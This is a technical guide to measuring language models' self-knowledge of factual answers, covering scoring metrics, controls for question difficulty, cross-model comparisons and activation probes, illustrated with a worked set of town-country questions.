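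The game doesn't measure self-knowledge as defined here, because a model could predict that it will answer "Uzbekistan" without being able to tell whether that answer is right. The Delegate Game or a direct question is a better choice for the worked set of towns.

### What converting the questions revealed

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier forum report from the same project, shows how a difference in format can look like a difference in self-knowledge. It first scored the Delegate Game by accuracy lift, an idea already used in the project's first report, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*. Accuracy lift is a model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer minus its accuracy on the whole set. Eight of 11 models had an above-chance lift on the science questions, but only two did on the factual ones. Models seemed to be better at judging their reasoning than their memory. That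 would be surprising, since people seem to find it easier to tell at a glance whether they know a fact than whether they can reason their way to an answer.

However, the two sets differed in format as well as subject. The science questions listed answer options and so tested recognition, while the factual questions tested recall. When the researchers added options to the factual questions, several models that had failed now succeeded. Removing the options from the science questions made success much less common. The gap was therefore mostly due to format.

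That could mean that options help a model judge its own knowledge, or only that they affect the score. Accuracy lift depends heavily on how often a model delegates. Suppose a model would get 120 of 200 questions right and delegates just 10, all of which it would have got wrong. All 10 delegations are correct, but accuracy rises only from 60 to 63 per cent. Lift also falls when a model gets questions right in the baseline test but wrong in the game. This happened more with short factual answers, because a new guess at an open question is hardly ever right, while a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

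The forum report then used the Matthews correlation, which compares the decision to answer with baseline correctness over all the questions. By this score, most models showed significant self-knowledge on all four sets, and the differences between sets were smaller. The highest value was 0.32. The later paper found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions (P = 0.32) or between formats (P = 0.08). The second P value is low enough that format may have a modest effect, so a designer should use a single format throughout.

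The forum report and the paper also disagree on several points.

| | Forum report | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 11 | 17 |
| Main score for delegation | Accuracy lift, then Matthews correlation | Partial correlation, with controls for surface cues |
| AUROC of token probabilities, multiple choice | "generally close to 1" | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Largest change in the Second Chance Game | A quarter of the ideal | Half of the ideal |
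| Effect of uncertainty on changing an answer | Less likely to change | More likely to change |

The disagreement about AUROC matters most. If the probabilities separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, the weak link between delegation and correctness would mean that models fail to use an excellent signal. If the AUROC is 0.75 at best, even a model that used the signal perfectly would often delegate the wrong questions. The paper's figures are safer to use because it is later and covers more models. The reversed effect of uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about the Second Chance Game in general.

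### How the mix of questions moves a score

Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly. It claims to know the answers to 130 questions and gets 100 of those right.

| | Claims to know | Claims not to know |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong | 30 | 50 |

F1, the score used for SelfAware, depends on which kind of question counts as the target, so a study that reports F1 has to state which kind it used. If the targets are the questions the model gets right, there are 100 hits, 20 misses and 30 false alarms, and F1 is 200/(200 + 20 + 30), or 0.80. If the targets are the questions it gets wrong, there are 50 hits, 30 misses and 20 false alarms, and F1 is 100/(100 + 30 + 20), or 0.67.

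An F1 of 0.80 is only 0.05 above the score of a model that always claims to know, which would get 240/(240 + 80), or 0.75, without any self-knowledge. On a set where it answers 90 per cent of the questions correctly, that model would score 0.95.

The Matthews correlation uses all four counts. It multiplies the two kinds of match, subtracts the product of the two kinds of mismatch, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

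(100 × 50 − 30 × 20) / √(120 × 80 × 130 × 70) = 4,400 / 9,347 = 0.47

Claims that always match whether the model answers correctly score 1, and claims unrelated to correctness score 0. For a model that always claims to know, the formula gives 0/0, which researchers usually treat as 0.

The Matthews correlation is fairer than F1, but it also depends on the mix of questions. The model above claims to know the answer to 83 per cent of the questions it gets right and 37.5 per cent of those it gets wrong. The table below keeps these two rates fixed and varies only the share of questions the model gets right.

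| Questions right | F1 | F1 if it always claimed to know | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

The model distinguishes right from wrong answers equally well on every set, but its F1 is highest and its Matthews correlation lowest on the easiest set. Its F1 on that set is still lower than that of a model with no self-knowledge.

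The Matthews correlation also depends on how readily a model claims to know. The model that delegated 10 questions, all correctly, would score only 0.28, because it answered another 70 questions wrongly. It might have had an excellent sense of which answers were doubtful but set its confidence threshold for answering too low. The forum report therefore goes too far in claiming that, if a model's confidence ranks its answers well, differences in this score can only come from how well the model attends to that confidence.

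The main score that Park and colleagues use, type-2 d′, stays the same in all three rows of the table:

d′ = z(share of right answers it claims to know) − z(share of wrong answers it claims to know)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. For the model above, d′ is 0.97 − (−0.32), or 1.29, a little above the level they call moderate. The score is fully independent of the model's threshold only if the model's confidence levels for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width. The score also becomes infinite if either share is 0 or 100 per cent, so small question sets need a correction.

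Their results for three commercial models on TriviaQA show why this matters. The last two columns before d′ follow from their published figures.

| Model | Questions right | Matches | Claims to know when right | Claims to know when wrong | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

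Gemini has the most matches but the lowest d′. Claude has the fewest matches because it denied knowing many answers it got right, but it was much less likely to claim knowledge of answers it got wrong. All three would have had more matches if they had answered yes every time. TriviaQA was also too easy for these models, as Claude's 53 per cent is based only on the 6.8 per cent of questions it missed.

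Habitually saying no can inflate the match rate in the same way. When Park and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with an existing method for teaching abstention, its match rate rose from 60 to 78 per cent, but d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. After training, the model answered only 21 per cent of the questions correctly, so always saying no would have given it a match rate of 79 per cent.

### Brier score and calibration error

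When the self-assessment is a percentage, researchers often use the Brier score. For each answer, they subtract the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from the stated confidence, written as a fraction, and square the difference. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so a perfect score is 0.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. The researcher sorts the answers into confidence bins, such as 60 to 70 per cent, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

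The five towns from the first worked example show how these scores can mislead. Model A was 60 per cent confident in every answer, while model B was 95 to 99 per cent confident but mostly ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. The third column below keeps model B's ranking but lowers its confidences to 80, 70, 55, 60 and 35 per cent, with the towns listed in the same order as before.

| | Model A | Model B | Model B, rescaled |
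|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| ECE, one bin | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |

Model A has a better Brier score and ECE than the original model B, although its confidence doesn't distinguish any of its right answers from its wrong ones. Rescaling gives model B the best Brier score but doesn't make its confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The rescaled model's ECE is 0.38 or 0, depending only on the bins. A set of five towns exaggerates this problem, but ECE always depends somewhat on the bins, and when replies cluster on three numbers, few bins contain any answers.

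The Brier score also improves as questions get easier. A model that gives its overall accuracy p as its confidence in every answer scores p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60 per cent accuracy and 0.09 at 90 per cent. Researchers can correct for this with a skill score:

skill = 1 − Brier score / [p(1 − p)]

This gives 0 for model A, −0.54 for model B and 0.32 after rescaling. Liu and colleagues explain that the Brier score has separate components for calibration, how informative the confidences are, and the difficulty of the set. The total alone doesn't show which component changed.

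Park and colleagues show that training can improve a model's calibration much more than its self-knowledge. They used an existing calibration method to train a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Its ECE fell from 73.3 to 2.1 per cent, but its AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. The training would greatly help someone who relies on the stated percentages, but it made the model only slightly better at telling which answers were wrong.

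### Where meta-d′ applies

Meta-d′ comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. It is a different measure from type-2 d′ and is meant to correct for how well the model does the task. The correction assumes that a model with better information about the answers also has more to base its confidence on.

Suppose a model is asked whether each city in a list lies in the northern or southern hemisphere, and it answers "north" for 90 per cent of northern cities and 30 per cent of southern ones. Its d′, which measures how well its answers separate the two kinds of city, is z(0.90) − z(0.30), or 1.81. The researcher then uses the model's confidence in its answers to estimate meta-d′. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes this as the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the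 observed relationship between confidence and correctness. If meta-d′ is 1.30, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, known as the M-ratio, is 0.72. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) interprets a ratio of 1 as using all the available information and a lower ratio as using only part of it. The paper recommends this approach where possible, but notes that recent work has challenged the long-held view that the M-ratio is independent of task performance and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

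Open questions pose a more basic problem, because a question such as "Which country does Gweru lie in?" has many possible answers and so offers no choice between two categories from which to calculate d′. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) used the M-ratio on such questions in an earlier version but has since withdrawn that measure. The calculation had derived both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forced their ratio close to 1. The revised version instead measures how much information the confidences carry about correctness. The survey by Liu and colleagues quotes M-ratios on short-answer questions of about 0.85 to 1.05 for token-based confidence and 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence. The first range is close to what the faulty calculation would produce for any model, so the comparison between the two kinds of confidence is doubtful.

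A designer could use meta-d′ by asking only two-option questions, but lucky guesses would then be common. It isn't worth changing the country questions to apply meta-d′.

### What to report together

For the worked set, the main result should be the AUROC of the token probabilities from a yes-or-no question, asked in a separate conversation before the model answers. The researcher should also publish the four counts for the yes-or-no claims, type-2 d′, and the scores of a model that always answers yes and one that always answers no. Readers can use the counts to calculate F1 or the Matthews correlation and compare the results with other studies. If a model has a high AUROC but a low d′, its probabilities distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong better than its yes-or-no claims do.

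When a model states its confidence as a percentage, researchers should report a Brier skill score and plot accuracy against confidence. If they report expected calibration error (ECE), they should specify the bins they used. A useful second format lets the model delegate questions or penalizes wrong answers, which shows whether the model acts on its self-assessment. For this format, researchers should report both how often the model answered and how accurate it was when it did.

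Unlike F1, AUROC does not depend directly on the proportion of right answers, but adding very obscure villages or invented towns can raise it. The researcher should therefore compare models on the same towns and also report AUROC within each population band. Resampling whole countries instead of single towns is the best way to estimate the uncertainty.

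## Separating self-knowledge from a sense of question difficulty

A high AUROC shows that a model tends to be more confident on the questions it gets right, but not why. The model may detect whether it can recall the fact, or it may only recognise that almost anyone would find the question hard, because the place is obscure or the answer is a precise number. Kadavath and colleagues raised the second possibility about P(IK), and it applies to every form of self-assessment. Park and colleagues point out that giving hard-looking questions lower confidence can make a model more reliable in practice without reflecting any self-knowledge.

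### A high score from two relations

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capitals of 100 countries and the elevations of 100 towns. The model gets 95 capitals and 5 elevations right. It claims to know every capital and no elevation.

| | Right, claims to know | Right, claims not to know | Wrong, claims to know | Wrong, claims not to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 95 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
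| Elevations | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Both | 95 | 5 | 5 | 95 |

The 100 right and 100 wrong answers make 10,000 pairs. In 9,025 of them, the right answer is a capital and the wrong one is an elevation, so the right answer has the higher confidence. In 25 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence, and the other 950 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (9,025 + 475)/10,000, or 0.95. Within each relation, however, the model's confidence is the same for every answer, so its AUROC is 0.5.

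Other scores have the same problem. Of the 200 claims, 190 match the answers, and type-2 d′ is 3.29, which is extremely high. But anyone who had read the questions could have made the same claims without ever using the model.

Real question sets have this fault too. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found that Llama-3-8B was nearly always right or nearly always wrong in many domains of ParaRel, a collection of factual questions. The domain alone was therefore a good predictor of whether an answer was right. Incomplete answer keys can strengthen this effect. If some towns lie on two rivers and the key lists only one, correct answers naming the other are marked wrong, and the river questions look harder than they are.

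The worked set of towns could have this problem because it includes a second relation, and the model should get far more countries right than regions. If the model claimed to know every country and no region, pooling the two relations for the 680 test towns would give an AUROC of 0.67. Asking both questions about the same towns doesn't prevent this, since the model may just expect regions to be harder.

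### Scoring within a population band

Using only one relation doesn't remove every clue to difficulty, because some towns are better known than others. In the pilot, the model's accuracy on the country question fell from each population band to the next smaller one. An observer who knew only each town's band, and was more confident about towns in bands with larger populations, would have an AUROC of 0.80 over all 500 pilot towns but only 0.58 over the two bands the designer chose for the main set.

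A set with a wide range of difficulty can therefore produce a high score from population alone. The remedy is to compare right and wrong answers only within the same relation and band, then average the results, so that an observer who knows only the band scores 0.5.

Even within a population band, a ski resort of 10,000 people may be much better known than a mining town of the same size. Accuracy also differs between countries. Splitting the towns by country, population and page views would leave too few in each group to compare, so the researcher has to account for these differences with a statistical model.

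### What the text alone predicts

The researcher can train a simple classifier to predict the model's errors from the question alone, without the model's activations or confidence. Its accuracy measures how well an outsider could predict those errors. In the worked set, the classifier could be trained on the 1,020 training towns, using the letters of each name, the number of tokens and the country, and then tested on new towns.

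Seo and colleagues make a similar comparison for classifiers that predict errors from a model's internal states. They assume that such a classifier's score combines information about the question with information about the model, and estimate the model's part by subtraction:

contribution of the model ≈ full score − score from the question alone

They conclude that existing methods for predicting a model's false answers rely heavily on the question. They also find that methods using this shortcut generalise poorly to different kinds of question, which is a practical reason to separate self-knowledge from a sense of question difficulty.

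Subtracting the text classifier's AUROC from that of the model's confidence gives only a rough estimate of self-knowledge. If the model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.75 and the classifier scores 0.70, self-knowledge may account for more than the 0.05 difference. The classifier may predict that a question is hard because it contains an obscure name, while the model separately detects that it can't recall the answer. These two signals overlap, and subtraction attributes the whole overlap to the text.

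The classifier also has the advantage of learning from a thousand of the model's graded answers, while the model may have had no such training. If the classifier predicts more accurately, the model's stated confidence is poor, but it could still contain information the classifier lacks. A better test is to add the model's stated confidence to the classifier's inputs and see whether its predictions for new towns improve.

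A weak classifier creates the opposite problem. If its only input is letters, it can't take into account that Gweru is a large town by Zimbabwean standards, or that Timbuktu is famous. A language model's confidence could easily beat it by reflecting general knowledge of the world, and that would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

### Adding popularity as a predictor

Page views and population supply some of the general knowledge that the letters lack. Ackerman controlled for surface cues in a similar way when testing delegation. For the towns, the researcher can use logistic regression, a standard method of predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several variables:

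log odds of a right answer = a + b × confidence + c × log(page views) + d × log(population) + country effect

If b is clearly above zero, the model tends to be right more often when it is more confident, even among towns in the same country with similar populations and page views.

This control can remove too much or too little. It can remove real self-knowledge, because a model learns about a popular town from the many texts that mention it. If the model detects that it has stored the town's country, some of that signal will look like popularity. The control can also leave in some of the model's sense of how widely known a town is, because page views measure how many people look up a town, not how often it appeared in the model's training text. The model's sense of this may be more accurate than page views, and b would then be positive even if the model had no self-knowledge.

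Adding more measures, such as the length of the town's Wikipedia article or the number of languages it appears in, reduces the second problem but makes the first worse. No list of predictors can conclusively separate self-knowledge from a sense of question difficulty, so another language model is worth using as the outside observer.

### One model predicting another

Another language model can use the same cues in a question and has probably learned from much of the same text. If model A can detect what it knows, it should predict its own errors better than model B can predict them. B may simply be worse at prediction, so a convincing result would also require B to predict its own errors better than A can.

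Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version with two 12-billion-parameter models of the same design. One was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict P(IK) from its own record on TriviaQA and, separately, from the other model's record.

When the target was model A, training A or B made almost no difference (AUROCs of 0.8633 and 0.8631). When the target was model B, training B gave 0.8717 and training A gave 0.8460. The paper calls the results "mixed but encouraging". The asymmetry would make sense if B was the model with the added web text, because B would have seen everything A had, while A could not have learned facts that appeared only in B's extra text.

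A later and larger comparison was less encouraging. In the peer-reviewed paper *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether they or another model would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. In the most relevant version, the predictor saw only the question. Each row below gives the AUROC for one target model.

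| Target | Partner | Predicts itself | Partner predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.737 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.728 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.756 | 0.714 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. In their main comparison, which uses accuracy, Llama3-70B predicted its own results correctly 77.6 per cent of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's correctly 78.2 per cent of the time. But Llama answers 78.3 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have done as well as either. The AUROCs are more informative. Averaging them over both models in a pair cancels out differences in general predictive skill, and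 self-prediction then leads by 0.013, 0.009 and 0.005 in the three pairs. With about 3,500 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.009, so these leads could be noise. The same calculation for Kadavath's two models also gives a lead of 0.013.

The predictor must not see the target's answer. When Xiao and colleagues included the answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama predicted its own with an AUROC of 0.788. Qwen knows more of the material, so it is better at checking answers, and that advantage could hide any self-knowledge Llama has.

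A single 8-billion-parameter model trained on the marked answers of eight models predicted each model's results better than a predictor trained on that model's results alone. The shared records helped even when the target model's answers were hidden, which suggests that the models find many of the same questions hard.

The best evidence for privileged access comes from a different task. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, and trained other models to predict the same responses. On kinds of prompt left out of training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own responses with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o predicted its own responses with 49.4 per cent accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's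 with 36.6 per cent.

More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama's behaviour stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's own behaviour by training it on another model's responses, without new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A fixed self-description learned before the change would not explain this shift.

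This is good evidence that a model can have information about its own behaviour that another model lacks. But, as with the Second Chance Game, a model can predict its response without knowing whether the response will be right. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates its response and then works out the requested feature, which would not require it to detect an error. The advantage also disappeared on a harder task, predicting whether the model would change its answer after a hint or a challenge. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent.

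Other studies of behaviour also disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether explanations help predict what a model will do, and found that a model's own explanations helped more than those from other models in all five families tested. But in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), when a model and a separate model were given the same record of the first model's past behaviour, the separate model predicted the first model's behaviour better, with average correlations of 0.28 for the separate model and 0.19 for the model itself. A self-advantage on one task is therefore weak evidence of an advantage on another, so a study of factual self-knowledge needs its own cross-model comparison.

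### Questions on which two models differ

Full question sets can hide a self-advantage because models tend to know the same facts. Suppose models A and B each get 60 per cent of the towns right, and are both right or both wrong on 80 per cent. An observer who knew all of B's results in advance but nothing about A would still predict A's results with an AUROC of 0.79, so B's self-knowledge would predict A's results almost as well as A's own self-knowledge.

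The solution is to compare the two models only on the towns that exactly one of them gets right. On these towns, model A is right whenever model B is wrong, and vice versa. If both models ranked the towns by the same sense of difficulty, an AUROC of 0.60 for A would mean exactly 0.40 for B. The two AUROCs would always average 0.5, however well the shared ranking predicted correctness on the full set. An average clearly above 0.5 therefore requires each model to tend to rank the towns it gets right higher than the other model ranks them.

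Kadavath and colleagues found 650 TriviaQA questions that only model A got right and 826 that only model B got right.

| Average P(IK) | Only A right | Only B right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave a higher P(IK) to the questions it could answer, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. If B's P(IK) had matched A's on every question, one of those differences would have been negative. This is the paper's clearest sign that P(IK) reflects information specific to each model, though the differences are small.

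Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied the idea to activations. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. The main models were versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full factual sets, where the models agreed on about 80 per cent of questions, another model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own. On the questions where the two models differed, the model's own activations worked better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. This advantage began about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the layers and grew from there. The probes showed no such advantage in mathematics.

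The effect is consistent but small. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the leads on TriviaQA ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. The published figures imply that the models' own probes scored only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions, and about 0.53 to 0.61 at the best layer. The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If the other model's activations show whether that model knows the answer, this information will favor the wrong prediction on every question in the subset. Some of the lead may come from this disadvantage, so a study should report how each model's own score compares with 0.5, as well as the lead.

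A result specific to one model can still reflect only coarse self-knowledge. If model A learned from more French text and model B from more Spanish text, A might claim to know French towns and B Spanish ones. Both would do well on towns that only one of them knows, without distinguishing one French town from another. Comparing towns within the same country can rule this out, but it requires many more towns.

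### Nineteen models and one scale of difficulty

Researchers who test many models can ask how much of the variation in confidence is shared among them. Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, published on the company's own website, analyzes 19 models. The questions came from SQuAD, a reading test, with the Wikipedia passages removed so that the models had to rely on memory. Each model gave its reasoning and then predicted whether it could answer correctly.

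The analysis assumes that a model answers yes when its underlying confidence is above its own threshold, and no when it is below. It estimates how closely these confidences are correlated for each pair of models, even if one answers yes much more often than the other. One factor, interpreted as a shared sense of difficulty, explained 55 per cent of the variance. A second explained 30 per cent, but Pareto AI considers it an artefact of models that nearly always give the same answer. Scrambling the questions while keeping each model's share of yes answers produced a similar second factor, of roughly 25 per cent, which supports that interpretation.

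The team then tried to reproduce these patterns in Mistral-7B, a model outside the group, by adding a fixed direction to its activations that made "yes" more or less likely. By adjusting only the strength of this addition, they matched each model's replies on about 80 per cent of questions. This figure means little without each model's share of yes replies, because a program that always says yes would also match 80 per cent of the replies of a model that says yes 80 per cent of the time.

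The 55 per cent figure doesn't establish Pareto AI's conclusion that the shared signal is probably not self-knowledge. Pareto AI reasons that real self-knowledge would be specific to each model. But if the models know mostly the same facts, they would make mostly the same claims even with perfect self-knowledge, and one factor would again dominate. The researcher has to check whether differences in the models' confidence correlate with differences in their results.

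Moran and Whiting (2026) ran that check in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, a longer preprint from the same company. They tested 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six sets of questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that only one claimed it could answer and measured whether that one did better. The association was slight and vanished when they adjusted for each model's overall accuracy. This adjustment matters because a model that is more accurate and more confident than its partner will produce the association without judging any single question well.

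Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but models trained for step-by-step reasoning often started solving the problem when asked about their confidence, so they were reporting on an attempt instead of predicting whether they would succeed. The same could happen with towns if a reasoning model recalls a town's country before saying whether it can.

These results are strong evidence that single yes-or-no claims contain little information specific to a model, though independent researchers should repeat them. They are weaker evidence about the confidence behind the claims. Each model gave one yes or no per question, so a model that was 55 per cent sure of one answer and 95 per cent sure of another would say yes to both. Kadavath's P(IK) and Ashuach's probes use finer measurements, and both detect a small effect. The evidence suggests that most of a good score on factual questions comes from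 difficulty that models share. A small part is specific to each model and is mostly missing from its yes-or-no claims.

### When a sense of difficulty uses internal signals

The shared part may still include self-knowledge. People often judge how hard a question is for others by how easily the answer came to them. A model may similarly rate a question about Gweru as hard because its own recall of Gweru is weak. Its judgement of difficulty would then depend on an internal signal about what it knows. Since other models learned from similar text, their recall would probably be weak too, and every cross-model test would count the signal as shared difficulty.

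There is some evidence against this for explicit ratings. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models rated how hard exam questions would be for students, and the ratings separated the models' own right and wrong answers with an AUROC of only about 0.55. The AUROC should have been higher if the ratings drew heavily on the models' own success in recalling answers. But the task was to imagine students, which may have required the models to disregard their own ability to answer, so the result is weak evidence about confidence in naming a town's country.

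This possibility affects which controls a researcher should use. Ackerman controls for the model's estimate of how many people would answer correctly, which may remove part of the self-knowledge under study. Page views and other models' results are safer controls because they don't come from the model being tested, though they can still overlap with what it knows.

A failed cross-model test therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks self-knowledge. It shows that the questions couldn't distinguish it from a shared signal. Planted facts can do so, because the researcher decides which copy of a model learns which facts. The controls for ordinary facts differ in what a positive result can exclude:

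| Control | Explanation it can exclude | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scores within relation and band | The type of question or the rough size of the town | Fame within a band; differences between countries |
| Gain over text and popularity | Cues that the classifier and the added measures capture | A finer sense of fame than page views provide |
| Each model predicts both | Difficulty that both models judge equally well | Broad strengths of each model, such as one region |
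| Towns where the models differ | Any ranking that the two models share | Broad strengths of each model |

The source of a model's confidence may not matter much to someone who only wants to know when to trust an answer. A model that declines elevation questions because they look hard will still avoid many errors. But the source is essential to a study of the model's internals, because a researcher who ignores it could mistake a signal of how famous a question's subject is for a signal of knowledge.

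### Minimum controls for the town questions

For the worked set, a reasonable minimum is:

1. Score the country and region questions separately. Within each, compare only towns in the same population band, and report the average AUROC.
2. Train a classifier on the name's letters and token count, the country, the population and the page views. Report its AUROC on new towns with and without the model's confidence.
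3. Run the baseline test and self-assessment on a second open model from another family with similar accuracy. Use each model's confidence to predict both models' results, and report all four AUROCs.
4. Report both models' AUROCs on the towns that only one of them gets right, along with their average.

Researchers can avoid extra training by using the second model's confidence in its own answers as its prediction of whether the first model will answer correctly. This slightly favours the first model, because the second model's confidence isn't an estimate of the first model's accuracy. If the first model predicts better, the researcher can train both on the first model's record, as Xiao and colleagues did, to check whether the result holds.

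The last control needs the most towns. If the models agree on 80 per cent of the 680 test towns, they differ on about 136. If each model is right on 68 of those, an AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.05, which puts it only two standard errors above chance. Prompting a model for its self-assessment requires no training towns, so the researcher can use all 1,700. The models would then differ on about 340 towns, and the standard error would fall to 0.03. Detecting an effect as small as the one Ashuach and colleagues found would still require several thousand more.

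## Using the questions to study the model's internal signals

The controls for difficulty test whether a model's confidence reflects more than how hard a question looks. With an open-weight model, a researcher can also look inside the network for the source of that confidence. The researcher records activations before the model answers, trains a probe on them to predict whether the answer will be right, and tests the probe on facts that weren't in its training data. Altering the signal the probe found then helps show whether the model's self-assessment depends on that signal or is only correlated with it.

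### Recording activations and training a probe

The researcher runs "Gweru lies in the country of" through the model and saves the activations at two points before the answer, the last token of the town's name and the final "of". If the researcher saved them after the model had written "Zimbabwe", the probe could check the answer instead of predicting it.

The simplest probe compares two averages. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the activations for all the questions a model answers correctly, do the same for those it gets wrong, and take the difference as a direction:

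w = average(right) − average(wrong)

score = (activations − midpoint of the two averages) · w / length of w

This example uses two numbers per activation, though real activations contain thousands. If the averages are (4, 3) for known towns and (1, −1) for unknown ones, w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A town with activations (3.5, 2) differs from the midpoint by (1, 1), so it scores (3 + 4)/5, or 1.4. A positive score means the town is more like the known ones along this direction.

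The probe's position matters because both templates put the town first. Without the worked examples at the start of the prompt, the activations at "Gweru" are identical for the country and region questions, so a probe there must give both questions the same score. A probe at "of", unlike one at the name, could detect that a model knows Gweru's country but not its province.

The researcher can test this directly with the 408 or so test towns in the worked set whose country the model should know. The researcher trains the probe at "of" on country questions only, then uses it to score the country and region questions about each of these towns. The model also knows the region of 180 of the towns, but not of the other 228. If the region-question scores separate these two groups no better than the country-question scores do, the probe is probably detecting how familiar the town is.

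### How a bad split inflates the score

A linear probe can memorise its training towns. The training block has only 1,020 towns, and a layer of a 9-billion-parameter model produces several thousand numbers per token. With more numbers than towns, the probe can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones, so its score on the training towns is not evidence of a signal.

The same problem affects the test if the researcher randomly splits the prompts, rather than the towns, into training and test groups. With four wordings per town and a quarter of the prompts held out, about 98 per cent of the test prompts concern a town that also appears in training. The probe can identify Gweru and output the label from training. To check for this, the researcher can give each town a random label, the same for all its wordings, and retrain the probe. The AUROC should be about 0.5. A much higher score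 means that some towns appear in both groups.

If the questions are split only by town, a probe can still use the country as a shortcut, so the worked set also holds out whole countries. If a model places 90 per cent of towns correctly in half of the countries and 30 per cent in the others, a probe that detects only the country has an AUROC of 0.81 on new towns but 0.5 on new countries. A gap between the new-town and new-country blocks can therefore indicate that a probe relies on the country.

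Choosing the layer can also inflate the score. A model with 42 layers and two recording positions gives 84 probes. If all of them were useless and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 0.58 on the 340 new towns by luck. The researcher should choose the layer using training towns alone. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions and used them only to choose the layer.

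### Probes that see only the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues studied six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each probe on TriviaQA and tested it on other kinds of questions, including 10,000 questions built from GeoNames, such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?". The models answered 46 to 80 per cent of these correctly, a suitable range for this kind of test.

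For comparison, they trained classifiers on a numerical summary of each question's text, which a separate OpenAI model produced. They also asked the models to state their confidence. The table gives AUROCs. All the trained methods used only TriviaQA as training data.

| Model | TriviaQA, text | TriviaQA, probe | Cities, text | Cities, stated confidence | Cities, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.663 | 0.500 | 0.732 |
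| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.759 | 0.826 | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.880 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.807 | 0.758 | 0.708 | 0.758 | 0.842 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.790 | 0.735 | 0.663 | 0.577 | 0.879 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.710 | 0.705 | 0.880 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.789 | 0.734 | 0.682 | 0.554 | 0.840 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, but on cities, the probe did better every time. The probe's advantage there seems to come from information that transfers between subjects, while the text classifier relied more on patterns specific to trivia. A researcher who tested only on more trivia might have concluded that the activations added nothing.

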